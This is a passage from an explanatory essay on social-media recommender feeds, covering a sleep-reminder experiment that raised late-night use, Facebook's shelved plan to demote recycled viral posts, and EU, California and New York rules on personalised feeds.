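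Users can also affect each other. If people with the redesigned feed share fewer hot takes, their friends on the old feed will see fewer too, and the test will understate the effect. A platform can check for this by giving the new feed to 10% of users in some towns and 80% in others, then comparing people who kept the old feed across the two groups of towns. If those in the 80% towns see fewer hot takes, the redesign is also affecting people who don't have it.

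### Sleep reminders that kept people watching

A field experiment published in June 2026 illustrates why a test should continue after an intervention ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days in spring 2022, the platform ranked these clips slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping the boost for each user once they had received one clip.

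The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, versus 2% of the second.

| Compared with users who got no boost | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% a week, for eight weeks |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% a week for six weeks, then no clear effect |

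Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to the recommender. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have watched them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The boost produced that evidence, and the system then changed what it recommended. Games' share of recommended videos rose by about 4% and stayed up for the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about books fell by about 2%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which the ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

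The increase in use is well established. The analysis overstates its precision by treating each user's eight days as independent, but both increases in the campaign week would still be clear if the eight days provided no more information than a single day.

The explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained less than games did, which is odd if the system had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. The researchers report that the feed changed most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. They acknowledge that the clips may also have made people like the app more.

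The campaign would have looked like a success to a team that counted how many people received a reminder. Measuring a week of late-night use would have shown that the campaign backfired, but would have missed most of the damage, because between two-thirds and four-fifths of the extra use over the nine weeks came after the campaign had ended. This estimate assumes that normal late-night use stayed steady.

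The platform retrains its models in batches rather than in real time, so a model can pick up unwanted patterns even from a slow feedback loop. Luo and colleagues describe the new recommendations as better matched to users, because people watched more of what they were shown. The researchers did not ask users whether they agreed, and someone who had stayed up watching later than they intended might not.

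Other interventions, including friction, could have the same side effect. A platform could test for this by adding a third group, which gets the intervention while the recommender ignores any reactions to it. The difference between the two treated groups would show how much of the effect comes from the recommender learning from those reactions.

### What better signals cost in retention

A company is more likely to keep a redesign that does not drive users away. Switching to a chronological feed seems to reduce use, judging by the fall in time spent in the 2020 Meta experiment. Adding other signals to an engagement-based ranking seems to affect use much less. Bluesky's diversified feed had little effect on logins, and the 0.03% rise in sessions from Meta's question about returning amounts to about one extra visit a year for someone who opens the app ten times a day.

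Longer tests can show that an early loss is temporary. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that people visited less at first when the company sent them far fewer notifications, but over about a year the loss disappeared and use of the app rose. Notifications are not a ranking signal, but a short test would have led the company to reject a change that eventually increased use.

This evidence is thin, and companies have more reason to report changes that helped retention than changes that hurt it. The evidence suggests that giving survey answers a modest role doesn't have to drive people away, but it doesn't show what would happen if considered judgement outweighed engagement whenever the two conflicted.

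### Facebook's plan to demote recycled posts

Even a change that staff expect to have few drawbacks may not go ahead. In 2021 TIME described a plan at Facebook to act against "manufactured virality", which means building a large audience by reposting content that has already gone viral elsewhere. This is an easy way to exploit a ranking that rewards reactions, because the content has already attracted them. Some pages that did this later turned to misinformation or scams.

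According to internal documents, such pages received 19% of all views of Facebook Pages but 64% of the views of misinformation on Pages. A view of one of these pages was therefore seven to eight times as likely to be of misinformation as a view of another page. If Facebook had halved their reach and nothing had replaced the lost views, views of misinformation on Pages would have fallen by 32% and total views of Pages by about 10%.

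Staff presented the plan to Mark Zuckerberg in April 2020. They said it would not reduce how often people logged in or how many likes they gave other content, though they wanted more research on how much it would help. After the meeting, they wrote that because of his feedback they were "deprioritizing" the work in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". He approved several of their other proposals, including one to demote content for individual users based on those users' feedback.

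Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the company had discouraged the research. He said that researchers had pursued the idea, that "initial results didn't demonstrate a significant impact", and that the researchers were free to continue.

Both accounts could be true, since staff may have stopped prioritizing the plan while some researchers kept studying it. Stone's statement also doesn't make clear whether the tests ruled out a useful effect or were too small to detect one, and he gave no figures that would settle the question.

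The documents don't prove that Zuckerberg rejected the plan in order to protect engagement. But TIME also reports that some researchers thought a crackdown might reduce "meaningful social interactions", the measure Facebook used to rank posts. So even if a team promises that logins and likes will hold steady, its change could lower another measure the company cares about.

### What European law requires

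The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This version doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so a quick reaction with an early lead could still do well there. Article 38 also doesn't require platforms to change the default feed, and few people change their settings.

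Articles 34 and 35 also require these platforms to assess every year whether their design, including their recommenders, creates serious risks, such as harm to public debate, children or mental health. They must then reduce the risks they find, and the law lists testing and adapting recommenders among the possible measures. A platform could meet this duty by slowing its feedback loop or changing the signals its recommender uses, but the law doesn't require either.

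The European Commission can challenge a platform's design choices. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

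The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors address the advantage given to quick reactions most directly. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the law.

Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal platform data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to study the risks of recommender systems. They could ask for the results of experiments a platform has already run, which might include the long tests that companies rarely publish, but they can't require it to run new ones. Platforms must also give researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

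### Minors' feeds in California and New York

American states have concentrated on children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the viewer. Platforms may not knowingly give a minor such a feed without a parent's consent. Judge Edward Davila (2026) explains in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that platforms must also let parents limit a child's time on the feed, with a default of one hour a day. From January 2027, platforms must follow state rules for assessing who is a minor.

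Meta, TikTok and Google argue that the feed provisions violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They say their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. On 5 August 2026 Davila refused to block the provisions while the case continues, calling a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

The word "perceived" matters because a feed trained on hasty reactions can reflect interests that people would disown. But the ruling depends on whether the company is expressing a view of its own, not on how accurately the feed reflects people's interests. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila distinguished personalisation from content moderation, which he accepted can express values. A law ordering platforms to demote hot takes would probably be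 harder to defend than SB 976, because it would tell them which kinds of speech to disfavour.

Even a rule about like counts can fail in court. SB 976 let parents hide the counts in their children's feeds, as Instagram's Project Daisy did. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked this provision because it treated speech differently according to its content. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* that the same ruling allowed the feed provisions to take effect.

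The companies have appealed against Davila's decision. Later in August he refused to suspend the provisions during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In October California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the provisions, arguing that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports the companies and argues that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts (Mackey, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, 2026).

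California has since passed a stricter law, AB 1709, for children under 16. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that the law bans features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and that Meta had just agreed to similar changes in an $18 billion settlement with American states. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that the law also covers personalised feeds.

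Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's teen social media law in September (MLex, 2026, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and it takes effect in January 2027 (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Meta, Google and TikTok filed lawsuits in November to block it (Patton, 2026, *Meta, Google and TikTok Sue to Block California Law Protecting Minors*). The companies rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

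New York published the final rules for its SAFE for Kids Act in July 2026. The rules restrict minors' access to feeds based on their past likes or engagement, and ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Parents can consent to the restricted features (WNYC, *New Yorkers will have to prove they're adults to scroll*). Platforms must comply by 25 January 2027 (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

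### Which rules reach the loop

| Rule | Effect on signals | Effect on lag |
|---|---|---|
| EU, feed without profiling | Removes personal signals for users who choose it | None |
| EU, risk duties | Could require changes | Could require changes |
| EU, guidelines on minors | Favour what children say they want over what they do | None |
| EU, researchers' access to data | None, but can reveal how signals work | None, but could help researchers measure it |
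| California, SB 976 | Removes most personal signals for minors unless a parent consents | None |
| California, AB 1709 | Bans personalised feeds for under-16s | None |
| New York, SAFE for Kids | Removes past likes and engagement for minors unless a parent consents | None |

SB 976 restricts the use of revealed preferences but allows some stated ones, because it exempts posts and authors that a user has "expressly and unambiguously" requested. But a ranking that predicted a teenager's survey answers would still use information about that teenager, so it would apparently need a parent's consent, as a ranking based on likes does. The law may therefore discourage one of the better ways to reduce the advantage of quick reactions.

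It may also not address the problem of speed. A feed that ranked posts by everyone's likes in the past five minutes would not need any information about the viewer, so it would seem not to meet the definition of an addictive feed. On such a feed, the one-liner about the street could still reach teenagers before anyone had finished reading the traffic post.

Lawmakers who wanted to slow the loop would have to specify which delay they mean. A rule limiting models to one update a day, for example, would not slow the effect of a user's own recent history on recommendations. A minimum delay on every signal would slow that effect, but it would also delay the response to reports of abuse unless the rule exempted them.
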